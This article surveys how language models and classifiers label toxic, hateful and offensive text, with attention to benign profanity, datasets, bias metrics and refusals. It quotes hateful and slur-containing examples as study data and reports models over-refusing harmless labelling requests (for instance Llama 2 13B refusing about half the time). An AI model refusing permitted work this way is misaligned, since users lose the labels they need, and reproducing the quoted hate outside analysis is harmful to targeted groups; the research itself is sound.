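# Bias in how large language models label toxic and offensive text, and the effect of profanity

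## Offensiveness labels and how language models assign them

Offensive language detection is the task of deciding whether a text is toxic, offensive, abusive or hateful. Website operators use it to filter comments, social scientists use it to measure the tone of public debate, and AI developers use it to clean training data and evaluate what their models write. Early tools were word lists and small purpose-built classifiers. Today people often ask a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, and use its reply as the label. Many of these models have a label default, which means they give one label more often than their evidence about the text warrants. Swear words also affect their answers, even when human readers don't find the text offensive.

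*Profanity as a cue* (Ye, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces its tests of language models with two sentences. One is a commuter's complaint, "The fucking train is late again", and the other is "Adam and Eve, not Adam and Steve", a slogan against gay couples that contains no profanity. Most people would call the slogan hateful and not be bothered by the complaint. A classifier that relies on individual words would flag the complaint and pass the slogan. Both labels would be wrong, but the number of sentences flagged would still be correct, at one out of two.

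Word-matching alone identifies hate speech poorly. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) collected tweets containing terms from Hatebase, a list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech, including "bird" and "charlie". They paid crowdworkers to read the tweets. Only 5% of the tweets were called hate speech by most of the workers who read them.

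### Four overlapping labels

"Hateful" is the narrowest of the usual labels. Davidson and colleagues reserve it for language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or that aims to derogate, humiliate or insult its members. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one, based on characteristics such as race, religion, disability and sexual orientation. "Death to all capitalists" is violent and names a group, but its gold label in HateCheck (the label that counts as correct in scoring) is non-hateful, because capitalists are not a protected group.

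"Toxic" is much broader. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) define it as anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation. They worked at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API, which became the standard tool for scoring toxicity. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out that Jigsaw's instructions to its raters were looser than its public definition. Raters could label a comment toxic if it was either rude or likely to drive people away. The train complaint is arguably rude but seems unlikely to make anyone leave a conversation, so its label depends on whether rudeness alone is enough.

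Datasets have contradictory rules for labelling a post "offensive". Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, count any post with profanity as offensive, so "WORST EXPERIENCE OF MY FUCKING LIFE" gets that label in their dataset, OLID, although it insults nobody. Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019), in *Social Bias Frames*, asked annotators about a post's overall rudeness, disrespect or toxicity, and whether anyone could find it offensive. Their annotators marked a post praising "the coldest video of all fucking time" as not offensive. A model that labels every post with a swear word offensive therefore follows OLID's rule but mislabels some posts in the *Social Bias Frames* dataset.

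The label "abusive" has similar problems. In *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018) gave crowdworkers separate definitions of offensive and abusive language. Offensive language used profanity or rudeness to insult a target. Abusive language was rude or hurtful and used profanity that might debase someone or might only show intense emotion. By those definitions the train complaint is abusive but not offensive, which is nearly the reverse of how people ordinarily use the words. The workers did not clearly separate the two labels. When around twenty of them judged each of 88 inappropriate tweets, votes for "offensive" and "abusive" tended to rise together, and the team merged both with "aggressive" before labelling 80,000 tweets.

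Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, compared six public datasets and concluded that most were incompatible because their makers had defined equivalent categories differently. Labels could also be inconsistent within a single dataset. In one, insults were supposed to be a kind of toxicity, but 301 comments were labeled "insult" and not "toxic".

Researchers pass these choices on to language models by pasting definitions into their prompts. One prompt in *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of datasets in African languages, counts swearing as abuse and restricts "neutral" to text without any bad language. A model following that prompt would have to label the train complaint abusive. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) gave human survey participants a definition that also emphasizes wording, describing offensive language as containing offensive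 terms and targeting no group in particular.

### Swear words, slurs and hostility

Profanity means swear words, whether or not the speaker aims them at anyone. A slur is a word that demeans a group, regardless of the sentence it appears in. HateCheck tests each separately, to show whether a model fails on one or both. A sentence that contains a slur is not necessarily hateful, since members of the group may reclaim the slur for everyday use among themselves.

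Benign profanity is text that contains swear words but that people do not judge hateful or offensive. It is common. Malmasi and Zampieri (2018) noted in *Challenges in Discriminating Profanity from Hate Speech* that people swear in informal talk without any antagonism, while classifiers often rely on swearing to detect hate and bullying. Implicit hate is hostility to a group expressed without slurs or profanity.

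Crossing hatefulness with profanity gives four cells. Ye and colleagues illustrate them with sentences, translated into English, from a multilingual dataset named REACT.

| | No profanity | Profanity |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | "There is no place for homosexuals in Namibia." | "How much longer will you grunt, you Russian-speaking freaks?!" |
| Not hateful | "Refugees from Ukraine talk about life under occupation." | "Black Namibians are some of the best fucking people out there!" |

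A classifier that responded only to swearing would correctly label offensive text that contains swearing and harmless text that doesn't, but it would miss offensive text without swearing and flag harmless text with it. It would still score very well on a test set made up mostly of profane hate speech and clean small talk.

The grid is only approximate, though. "Freaks" is an insult rather than a swear word, at least in translation. The rows also cover only hate, so the cell with the late train example includes offensive posts as well as benign ones. For example, "You're a fucking moron" belongs there because it attacks one person and no group, but it comes from a post that annotators for Sap and colleagues marked as offensive.

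### Datasets that recur

Six datasets come up repeatedly in tests of language models:

- SBIC, the Social Bias Inference Corpus of Sap and colleagues, holds 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites, with three annotators per post answering yes, maybe or no on offensiveness.
- Civil Comments holds about 1.8 million comments from a defunct commenting platform. Each has a toxicity score equal to the share of raters who called it toxic, usually out of ten according to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023). Researchers can turn the score into a yes or no at 0.5, as in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020).
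- OLID holds 14,100 tweets, about a third of them offensive under the rule that any profanity counts.
- The Davidson 2017 dataset holds 24,802 tweets with Hatebase terms, under three labels: hate speech, offensive but not hateful, and neither. About three quarters are in the middle category.
- HateXplain holds 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, a social network. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, had three annotators label each post as hateful, offensive or normal and highlight the words behind a hateful or offensive label.
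- HateCheck holds 3,728 short test cases in 29 functional tests, each of which checks one behaviour of a classifier. One test consists of 100 harmless sentences with swearing.

Gold labels are usually a majority of quick human judgements, and some are wrong. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that two researchers reviewed 597 HateXplain posts for which a model's label differed from the gold label. They judged 335 of the cases problematic, including posts labelled "normal" that contained derogatory language about a group.

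### From text to label

A language model labels a text by continuing a prompt that contains an instruction and the text. Ye and colleagues instructed the model to act as a content-safety moderator and choose exactly one label from a list, without refusing. This is zero-shot classification, since the prompt contains no labelled examples. The model computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. When the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, is zero, it outputs the most probable one.

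A model's reply cannot always be converted into a label. Dönmez, Vu and Falenska (2024), in *Please note that I'm just an AI*, asked sixteen models, from small open ones to GPT-4, whether posts were offensive, then matched the replies against lists of phrases that meant yes or no. Some replies fitted neither list because the model refused, picked both options, or remarked that the post was not real. Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, gave such replies close to 80% of the time. A careless script could easily mislabel a refusal set off by a swear word as "not offensive".

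Researchers can also ignore the generated text and compare the probabilities the model assigns to each label. Suppose a model gives "offensive" a probability of 0.30 and "harmless" 0.20, with the remainder spread over other words. The offensive label's share of the two labels' combined probability is then 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.60. This method shows how close the call was, which a single generated word does not, but some commercial services do not provide the probabilities.

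Developers train a classifier on many labelled texts to answer one fixed question, so it needs no prompt. It returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. Perspective API is the best-known example, and Google will shut it down on 31 December 2026. Someone has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often chose this threshold ad hoc (0.7, for example) and often did not report it. A Civil Comments score of 0.7 means roughly that seven in ten raters objected to the text, but a Perspective score, which is easy to confuse with it, is not the share of readers who would object.

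A guard model, such as Llama Guard or ShieldGemma, is a language model trained specifically to classify text as safe or unsafe. It takes a written policy along with the text, so an operator can change the definition of unsafe without retraining the model. Hartmann and colleagues object that this leaves the definition to whoever writes the prompt, and that people track prompt versions no more carefully than they tracked model versions.

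Most general-purpose models have also had further training that may affect how they label text. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on instructions paired with correct answers. For example, an instruction might include a film review and ask about its tone, with "positive" as the correct answer. The model learns to return a label when asked for one. In preference tuning, people or another model judge which of several answers is better, and developers train the model to give answers like the preferred ones. The best-known form of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

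Developers use preference tuning partly to make models refuse harmful requests, but the tuned models can also refuse harmless ones. Dönmez and colleagues give the example of "How can I kill a Python program?", a programming question that can trigger a safeguard because it contains the word "kill". The same sensitivity could plausibly affect labelling, where the user only wants someone else's offensive words classified.

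### Counting the errors

Take 1,000 invented posts, 200 of them offensive by their gold labels, and a model that marks 250 as offensive.

| Gold label | Model answers "offensive" | Model answers "not offensive" |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive (200) | 150 true positives | 50 false negatives |
| Not offensive (800) | 100 false positives | 700 true negatives |

Suppose 200 of 1,000 posts are offensive, and a model labels 250 posts as offensive, 150 of them correctly. Precision is the share of the model's offensive labels that are correct, 150 / 250 = 0.60. Recall is the share of offensive posts that the model labels as offensive, 150 / 200 = 0.75. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.67, and is low whenever either of them is low. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the model labels as offensive, 100 / 800 = 12.5%. The model also assigned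 50 more offensive labels than there were offensive posts, and prediction bias expresses this surplus as a proportion.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 85% here, only five points above what a model would score by always answering "not offensive". On Civil Comments, where 8% of comments are toxic, a model that always answered "not toxic" would reach 92%.

An average over several labels can hide poor performance on one of them. The best classifier that Davidson and colleagues trained had an overall F1 of 0.90, but on hate speech, the rarest label, its precision was 0.44 and its recall 0.61. A perfect score on one kind of text may also mean very little. When Röttger and colleagues ran SiftNinja, a commercial filter, on HateCheck, it flagged none of the 100 sentences with harmless swearing, but it also flagged only 2 of the 140 sentences that expressed hate with profanity.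 It had a perfect score on harmless swearing because it flagged almost nothing in either group, not because it had learned to distinguish them.

Whether a label is a false positive depends on the question used to assign the gold label. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl and colleagues (2018) gave offensive but not hateful text to classifiers whose only labels were hateful and not hateful. Most did no better than chance at labeling it not hateful, and their "hate" label tracked offensiveness more than hatefulness.

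A false positive may cost people a post, or put them in a dataset as hate speakers, when they have only sworn about a train or quoted an insult to object to it. When a model misses a hateful slogan, the people it targets continue to see it. Both errors often affect the same people. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective disproportionately flagged African-American English, LGBTQIA+ content and reclaimed slurs, while it under-detected hate against marginalised groups. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) had warned that biased models could, at worst, discriminate against the groups they were designed to protect.

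## How over- and under-assignment are measured

A model that gives every text the same label can have the same F1 for that label as a model that labels most texts correctly. *LLM Sensitivity Challenges in Abusive Language Detection* (Zhang, Hangya and Fraser, 2025) shows this with ten texts, five abusive and five harmless. A model that labels all ten harmless has a precision of 5/10 and a recall of 5/5 on the harmless label, so its F1 for that label is 0.67. Another model correctly labels three of the harmless texts and four of the abusive ones. It labels four texts harmless in total, so its precision on that label is 3/4, its recall is 3/5, and its F1 is also 0.67.

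Zhang and colleagues therefore count how often a model uses each label, and compare that with the gold labels:

prediction bias = (times the model gives the label − gold cases of the label) / gold cases of the label

For the abusive label, the model that labels everything harmless has a prediction bias of (0 − 5)/5 = −100%. The other model assigns the label six times, so its bias is (6 − 5)/5 = +20%. Negative values mean under-assignment and positive values mean over-assignment.

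Many researchers guard against lopsided answers by reporting macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for all the labels. It separates these two models, at 0.33 and 0.70, but it can't show which label a model overuses. On HatEval, a set of tweets about immigrants and women, Llama 2-Chat 7B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 both had a macro F1 of about 67%, although Llama gave the hate label 15% too often and GPT-3.5 gave it 16% too rarely. The direction of the error matters to people who use the totals. *Not in My Backyard* (2025), which used language models to track hostility to homeless people, reports the gap between the model's rate and the human rate because its municipal partners wanted to know whether a monitor inflated the figures.

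Prediction bias can also hide errors. Correct labels cancel out of the formula, which leaves false positives minus false negatives, divided by the number of gold cases. A word-matching classifier that wrongly flags the train complaint and misses the slogan against gay couples would have a prediction bias of zero. Zhang and colleagues report F1 and prediction bias together for this reason.

### One classifier on several datasets

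Prediction bias also depends on prevalence, the share of texts that are offensive by their gold labels. Call this share p, and suppose there are N texts. A model with true positive rate TPR (another name for recall) and false positive rate FPR gives the offensive label to TPR × pN offensive texts and to FPR × (1 − p)N harmless ones. Subtracting the pN gold cases and dividing by pN gives:

prediction bias = TPR + FPR × (1 − p)/p − 1

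The fraction (1 − p)/p is the number of harmless texts for each offensive one, so the same false positive rate produces more false positives per offensive text when offensive texts are rarer. A hypothetical classifier that catches 90% of offensive texts and flags 20% of harmless ones at every value of p would score as follows.

| Test set | Share offensive | Prediction bias | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
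| Davidson 2017, hateful and offensive merged | 83% | −6% | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| A balanced set | 50% | +10% | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| OLID (test set) | 28% | +42% | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Civil Comments | 8% | +220% | 0.28 | 0.43 |

The model would seem far too sensitive if tested only on Civil Comments, and slightly lenient if tested only on the Davidson tweets. It wrongly flags as many texts as it misses when two thirds of the texts are offensive.

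This makes averages over several datasets hard to interpret. Prediction bias can't exceed +100% on a balanced set, but on Civil Comments it can reach +1,150%. The average of +139% that Zhang and colleagues report for Llama 2-Chat comes almost entirely from +508% on Civil Comments, since the other three datasets gave between +2% and +29%. Most of that outlier is due to the small share of toxic comments in Civil Comments. The F1 and bias figures for HatEval imply that Llama flagged about 69% of hateful tweets and about 35% of the rest, and the same rates on Civil Comments would have produced a bias of about +370%.

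The problem is even worse for a platform that polices rare content. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, use the same algebra at Pinterest, where a language model labels a daily sample of what users see. If one view in 1,000 is of forbidden content, a model with 90% recall (TPR) and a 0.1% false positive rate (FPR) overstates the problem by 90%. They therefore tune their prompts mainly to reduce false positives. If they know both error rates, they can also recover the true share as (measured share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), though this doesn't tell them which posts the model got wrong.

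### Separating ability from leaning

A high false positive rate can have two causes. The model may be bad at telling offensive texts from harmless ones, or it may be good at it and flag a text on slight suspicion. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1940s and 1950s, separates the two. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) applies it to people who moderate content. In this model, a moderator gathers evidence that a post breaks the rules and reports the post if the evidence exceeds some threshold. The theory has one number for how well the evidence separates the two kinds of post, and another for where the threshold lies:

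d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

c = −(z(TPR) + z(FPR)) / 2

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.2) is −0.84. The hypothetical classifier above has d′ = 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12 and c = −(1.28 − 0.84)/2 = −0.22. The d′ value means the average offensive text gives 2.12 standard deviations more evidence of offence than the average harmless one. The c value means the threshold is 0.22 standard deviations below the midpoint between those two averages, so the classifier is biased towards the label "offensive". *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same formulas to language models' decisions about when to act, and calls a positive c conservative. Prevalence appears in neither formula, so d′ and c are the same for every row of the table above.

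*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) reports error rates for current models. The test used 1.25 million comments from Civil Comments, 7.6% of which a majority of crowd annotators had labelled toxic. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled all of the comments, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled a 5% sample. Qwen2.5-7B is a small open model, and Detoxify is a purpose-built classifier. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

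| Labeller | Comments flagged | Prediction bias | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0% | +650% | 1.32 | −0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27.1% | +261% | 1.39 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 22.3% | +193% | 1.27 | +0.25 |
| Detoxify (threshold 0.6) | 3.8% | −50% | 1.87 | +1.32 |

Qwen and the two Claude models separate toxic from harmless comments about equally well, at least by the crowd's standard, but Qwen flags over twice as many comments because its threshold is much lower. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, is 0.25 for Haiku and 0.10 for Qwen, so comparing the models by kappa would have made this difference in threshold look like a difference in skill.

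Haiku flags almost three times as many comments as the crowd, even though its c is on the conservative side. This is possible because c = 0 is where the false positive rate equals the rate of missed toxic comments. Civil Comments has about twelve harmless comments for each toxic one, so equal rates would produce about twelve times as many false positives as misses. To match the crowd's total, a model needs a threshold far above the midpoint. Zero-shot prompts usually don't mention how rare toxicity is, so over-assignment on such a dataset may come partly from misestimating the base rate rather than from a bias toward the label "toxic". Neither c nor the ratio of flagged comments is enough on its own to establish a label default.

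The formulas assume that the evidence for both kinds of text follows bell curves of equal width. If so, moving the threshold should change c but not d′. This held for Detoxify, whose d′ went from 1.87 to 1.88 when Yue lowered its threshold until it flagged as many comments as the crowd did. But Qwen's d′ fell from 1.32 to 0.97 when its threshold was raised to match the crowd's total, so its close match with Haiku in the table holds only at the thresholds used there. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version of the theory for unequal widths. It also recommends the area under the ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold and doesn't assume bell curves. Both methods require graded scores rather than a single yes or no.

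If a model never labels a text "abusive", both its rates are 0 and d′ can't be calculated, because z(0) is minus infinity. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the number of flagged texts in each class and 1 to the class total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does this in a study of whether people can recognise AI teammates. For the model that called all ten texts harmless, both rates become 0.5/6, which gives d′ = 0 and c = +1.38. These values describe the model far better than an F1 of 0.67. The exact value of c means little, though, because the same behaviour on 100 texts of each kind would give +2.58.

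All of these measures average over the whole test set, so they can miss over- or under-assignment that affects only some texts. Yue found that Haiku flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that didn't contain "you" or a related word, and 51% of those with four or more. In another run, Haiku scored comments from 0 to 100, and Yue flagged the highest-scoring ones, matching the number the crowd had called toxic. This made prediction bias almost zero by construction, but non-toxic comments with four or more such words were still 5.1 times as likely to be flagged as those with none. Swear words could plausibly distort labels in the same way without changing the total number flagged, and detecting this would require comparing texts with and without them.

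### Leanings that exist before the model reads the text

A model's threshold for assigning a label depends partly on the prompt and the label names. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tested this by asking GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to classify a text with no content. Their prompt gave one negative and one positive film review with their labels, then "N/A" in place of a third review. An unbiased model would have split its probability evenly between the two labels, but GPT-3 assigned 61.8% to "Positive".

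"Calibrate Before Use" found that GPT-3 favoured labels that appeared often in the prompt's examples or near the end of the prompt. When the first three examples were positive and the fourth was negative, the smallest version tested called nearly 90% of reviews negative. GPT-3 also favoured words that are common in ordinary text. In a topic classification task with equal numbers of each topic, it chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist". Zero-shot prompts contain no examples, so only the preference for common words and the effects of the template can affect them.

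These leanings mostly moved the threshold between labels. With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 labeled too many reviews positive when the cutoff was a probability of 0.5. A cutoff of 0.68 would have made it 94% accurate, so it could already distinguish good reviews from bad ones.

*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) sorts the possible causes of label bias by the part of the input they come from. Vanilla-label bias is a preference for a label name itself, for example because it is a common word. Context-label bias comes from the prompt template and any examples. Domain-label bias comes from the vocabulary of the texts being labelled. In the paper's example, a model deciding whether patients are sick or healthy might lean towards "sick" when it sees ordinary medical vocabulary, because medical notes are usually about sick people.

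They tested for domain-label bias on a Twitter hate speech dataset with nearly equal numbers of hateful and neutral tweets. When they replaced the tweet in the prompt with random English words, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, showed no preference between "hate" and "neutral". When they used random words from the dataset's tweets instead, GPT-J gave "hate" a probability of 0.95. It also labelled most of the real tweets hateful, whichever examples they put in the prompt.

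To compare datasets, they measure how far the probabilities move between the two kinds of random text:

domain-label bias = ½ × the sum over labels of |P(label | random English words) − P(label | random words from the dataset)|

If the English words gave exactly 0.5 for each label, the hate speech result would be ½ × (0.45 + 0.45) = 0.45, close to 0.5, the maximum possible in that case. Among 24 datasets, those for detection tasks such as hate and irony had the largest values. On three tasks with severe bias, larger versions of GPT-3 did no better than small ones.

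It is debatable whether this result shows a default in the strict sense. Random words from a hate speech dataset may well include a slur or the name of a targeted group, and a human shown them might also guess "hate". But the test does show that GPT-J could reach the label from vocabulary alone, without a sentence, and that weakness would make a model mislabel benign profanity. GPT-J and GPT-3 are also very old by the standards of late 2026. An instruction-tuned GPT-3 still had the problem, but we can't assume the effect is the same size in current models.

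Inputs that are meant to be empty can themselves push a model towards a label. Fei and colleagues found that "N/A" was a poor neutral point for sentiment, and that a single random English word worked better on average. In an example from *Batch Calibration* (2023), a model has to decide whether a sentence answers a question. When both are replaced with "N/A", the model leans towards yes, probably because the two strings match. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that the various tests all amount to choosing a reference point for one threshold: the score for an empty input, the score for random words from the dataset, or the average score over a batch of real texts. The same model can therefore look biased by one reference and neutral by another.

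Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, use real texts with known gold labels instead of artificial inputs. They average the model's probabilities separately for each gold label, then average those averages so that a common label doesn't count for more. Their BiasScore is half the sum of the absolute differences between the resulting probabilities and an even split. A model that averages 0.55 for "yes" and 0.45 for "no" scores only 0.05, but it will never answer "no" if it gives "yes" 0.55 on every text.

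So they also measure outcomes with the relative standard deviation of accuracy across labels (RSD), which is the spread of the accuracies for the different labels divided by overall accuracy. In the ten-text example, the model that calls everything harmless is 100% accurate on harmless texts and 0% accurate on abusive ones, so its RSD is 0.5/0.5 = 1. The model with seven right answers is 60% and 80% accurate, so its RSD is 0.1/0.7 = 0.14. Across 279 classification tasks, Llama 2 models had an RSD of 0.6 or more with two or fewer examples in the prompt. Eight examples lowered it to around 0.4. Like macro F1, RSD doesn't show which label the model favors, so prediction bias is still needed.

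Tests that compare probabilities are harder to run on closed commercial models. *RBCorr* (2026) suggests sampling many answers at a high temperature and counting how often each one appears, but warns that this may be less precise.

### Wording and order of the options

The number of words in a label can also affect which label a model chooses. A model assigns a probability to each word fragment in turn, and a label's probability is the product of these. If "not" has a probability of 0.5 and "offensive" then has 0.8, "not offensive" gets 0.40. That is lower than a one-word label at 0.45, even though "not" was the most likely first word. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) treats length as a separate source of label bias. Researchers can adjust for length, as Reif and Schwartz did, or use single letters as labels.

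Zhang and colleagues tried several orders for the options, such as "normal, offensive, or hatespeech" and "hatespeech, normal, or offensive". For each model they kept the prompt with the best macro F1 on separate development data. Macro F1 doesn't distinguish over-assignment from under-assignment, so the chosen prompt may not be the least biased, though the method is reasonable for showing each model at its best. The models also ended up with different prompts. Llama 2 answered with a number from 0 to 2 and GPT-3.5 answered with a word, which could explain some of the difference between their results.

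*Represented but misread* (2026), a study of whether models recognise AI-written text, checks signal detection theory by reversing the order of the answer options or telling the model that 20, 50 or 80% of the texts are by AI. Either change should move the model's threshold (c) without changing its ability to tell texts apart (d′).

The choice of which answers count as a flag can have a much larger effect. Yue's main prompt offered "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic". When both toxic answers counted, Haiku flagged 22.3% of comments. When only "very toxic" counted, it flagged 0.9% and found 6% of the toxic comments. Its prediction bias went from +193% to −88%, although its answers were the same. Chance has little effect on such differences. When Yue had Haiku label the sample again, only 2.4% of its flags changed.

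The question put to the model should also be about the same category that the gold labels mark. Yue ran Haiku twice on Reddit and Gab conversations with gold labels for hate speech, asking about toxicity in one run and hate speech in the other.

| Posts | Gold hate speech | Flagged as toxic | Flagged as hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 23.6% | 47.6% (bias +102%) | 14.8% (bias −37%) |
| Gab | 43.3% | 63.6% (bias +47%) | 41.0% (bias −5%) |

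A researcher who used the toxicity question would report heavy over-assignment, even though Haiku under-assigned the label the annotators used. Many of the extra flags may be correct, since an insult can be toxic without being hateful.

A definition in the prompt can help with this. In *Watch Your Language* (2023), GPT-3.5 was significantly worse at detecting toxic comments without one. But a model may not follow the definition it is given. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) tests for this with a rule that allows mild swearing, because existing safety datasets often flag any profanity, whoever it is aimed at. A model that flags mild swearing despite the rule is probably applying what it learned in training.

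### Refusals and other invalid answers

The formulas above don't account for refusals. Dönmez and colleagues treated refusals as a third outcome and scored them as wrong. Some models also repeated the input or continued the post instead of judging it. Llama 2 13B refused 48% of the time on average, and between 34% and 63% depending on which of three prompts it received.

This model would look very different under other scoring methods. The figures in the table below are calculated from its average precision and recall on 4,347 posts, of which 2,407 were offensive. They are approximate because the published precision and recall are averages over the three prompts.

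| Treatment of invalid answers | Accuracy | Prediction bias for "offensive" |
|---|---|---|
| Score them as wrong | 16% | −80% |
| Leave them out | 78% | about 0 |
| Read them as "offensive" | 61% | +63% |

Depending on how refusals are scored, the same replies can make the model seem useless, fairly good and unbiased, or oversensitive. Counting a refusal as "offensive" is defensible, because a filter might block any post that its model declines to discuss. Counting it as wrong is fair to a user who needed an answer, but can make a model appear lenient when it is actually oversensitive.

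Zhang and colleagues took the first word fragment of each reply as the label and excluded the text if that fragment wasn't a valid option. This is safe only if the excluded texts resemble the rest. Dönmez and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B gave even more invalid answers to posts with profanity, so excluding those would remove many of the posts most relevant to how swearing affects labels. Refusal rates also differ by dataset. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often nine models refused to rewrite offensive posts politely. They refused between 2.7% and 16.9% of the Davidson tweets, while Mixtral refused 32.5% of the HateXplain posts. The paper's tentative explanation is that HateXplain contains many names of social groups. These rates may not apply to labelling, which is a different task.

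Detecting refusals takes some care. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase like "I cannot" or was under 50 characters long. It exempted numerical ratings from the length rule because a correct rating is a single character. One-word labels would need the same exemption.

Some researchers try to prevent refusals instead. Ye and colleagues told their models not to refuse, and Zhang and colleagues asked for one-word answers. Comparing label probabilities also always produces a label, but it can hide a refusal. In the earlier example, the two labels together had only half of the probability, and the other half might have belonged to a refusal such as "I can't help with that".

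For current models on ordinary comments, how a study treats replies without a usable label may hardly matter. Yue limited replies to five tokens and found no usable label in 0.012% of Haiku's replies and 0.079% of Sonnet's. Most of Sonnet's failures were explanations cut off by the limit. Among runs that used the toxicity question on the other datasets, the highest rate was 4.6%, for Sonnet on a set of Reddit threads, and most of those entries were empty.

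## How human annotators label profanity

Prediction bias, F1 and d′ are all calculated as if the gold labels were correct. Those labels usually come from a few crowdworkers who each read a post once, without context, and answer a question about it.

In SBIC, Sap and colleagues found that two annotators of the same post gave the same answer about its offensiveness 76% of the time, but some of that agreement is luck. About 45% of all answers were "offensive", so two answers picked at random from the whole dataset would differ about 49% of the time (2 × 0.45 × 0.55). Krippendorff's alpha compares this with the 24% disagreement between people who read the same post:

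alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance = 1 − 0.24/0.49 = 0.51

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. SBIC's 0.51 is high for this field, and Sap and colleagues contrast the dataset with an earlier hate speech study that had an alpha of 0.22.

The 76% pairwise agreement also implies that many of the gold labels were decided by one vote. If three annotators can only answer yes or no, all three pairs agree in a unanimous vote, and one of the three pairs agrees in a two-to-one vote. If u is the share of unanimous posts, pairwise agreement is u + (1 − u)/3, which equals 0.76 when u = 0.64. So about 36% of posts had a two-to-one vote, and replacing one annotator could have reversed the label.

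Agreement also depends on the label. In the Davidson 2017 dataset, a majority of coders labelled 76% of tweets offensive and all coders agreed on 53%, so about seven in ten offensive labels were unanimous. For hate speech the figures were 5% and 1.3%, so about one in four labels was unanimous. Davidson and colleagues had told coders that a word, however offensive, doesn't by itself make a tweet hate speech. But some coders apparently skimmed and labelled a tweet about realising "how curiosity is a b*tch" as hate speech, perhaps because they took Curiosity for a person.

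Labels also depend on how the question is worded. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, asked crowdworkers whether tweets were offensive to them and whether they could be offensive to anyone. For tweets in African American English (AAE), a set of dialects common among Black Americans but not limited to them, 26.9% of answers to the first question were "yes", compared with 42.5% of answers to the second. SBIC uses the "anyone" question because it catches more offensive posts. Its gold labels therefore include offence that annotators imagined other people taking, and a model asked only whether a post is offensive may reasonably give fewer positive answers.

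### How keyword sampling ties words to labels

Offensive posts are rare, so researchers often search for them by keyword. The Davidson 2017 dataset consists of tweets containing terms listed in Hatebase, and most of the harmless ones use the term in an innocent sense. A classifier could therefore do well by learning which terms are real swear words. The dataset has no offensive tweets without a listed term, so researchers can't use it to test whether the classifier would miss them. Davidson and colleagues recommended looking for hateful training data that doesn't depend on particular keywords.

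Words and labels are also strongly linked in OLID, partly because its rules count any profanity as offensive. Pamungkas, Basile and Patti (2020), in *Do You Really Want to Hurt Me?*, searched its 13,240 training tweets for 349 swear words and found 1,320 tweets with at least one. By their counts, 84% of those tweets have the gold label "offensive", compared with 28% of the rest. If the annotators had followed the rule strictly, the first figure would be close to 100%. Some of the shortfall is because the word list includes mild or ambiguous terms such as "hell" and "gay". But the annotators also labeled a tweet thanking someone for brightening up "my shitty day" as not offensive, so they sometimes ignored the rule when the swearing was friendly.

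Names of groups can acquire the same kind of association. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), which reviews evidence on who automated moderation harms, notes that identity terms become false signals of toxicity when they appear disproportionately in abusive training examples.

### How much swearing is abusive

Pamungkas and colleagues labelled individual swear words rather than whole tweets. For each of the 1,511 swear words in the OLID tweets, they judged whether the author was using it to insult or abuse a person or group. They judged 891 of them (59%) not abusive. Even in tweets with the gold label "offensive", 728 of 1,296 swear words were judged not abusive, including the one in "I was definitely drunk as shit". Most of the non-abusive uses added emphasis or expressed a feeling.

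The shares vary a lot by word:

| Swear word | Uses judged not abusive |
|---|---|
| n*gga | 84% |
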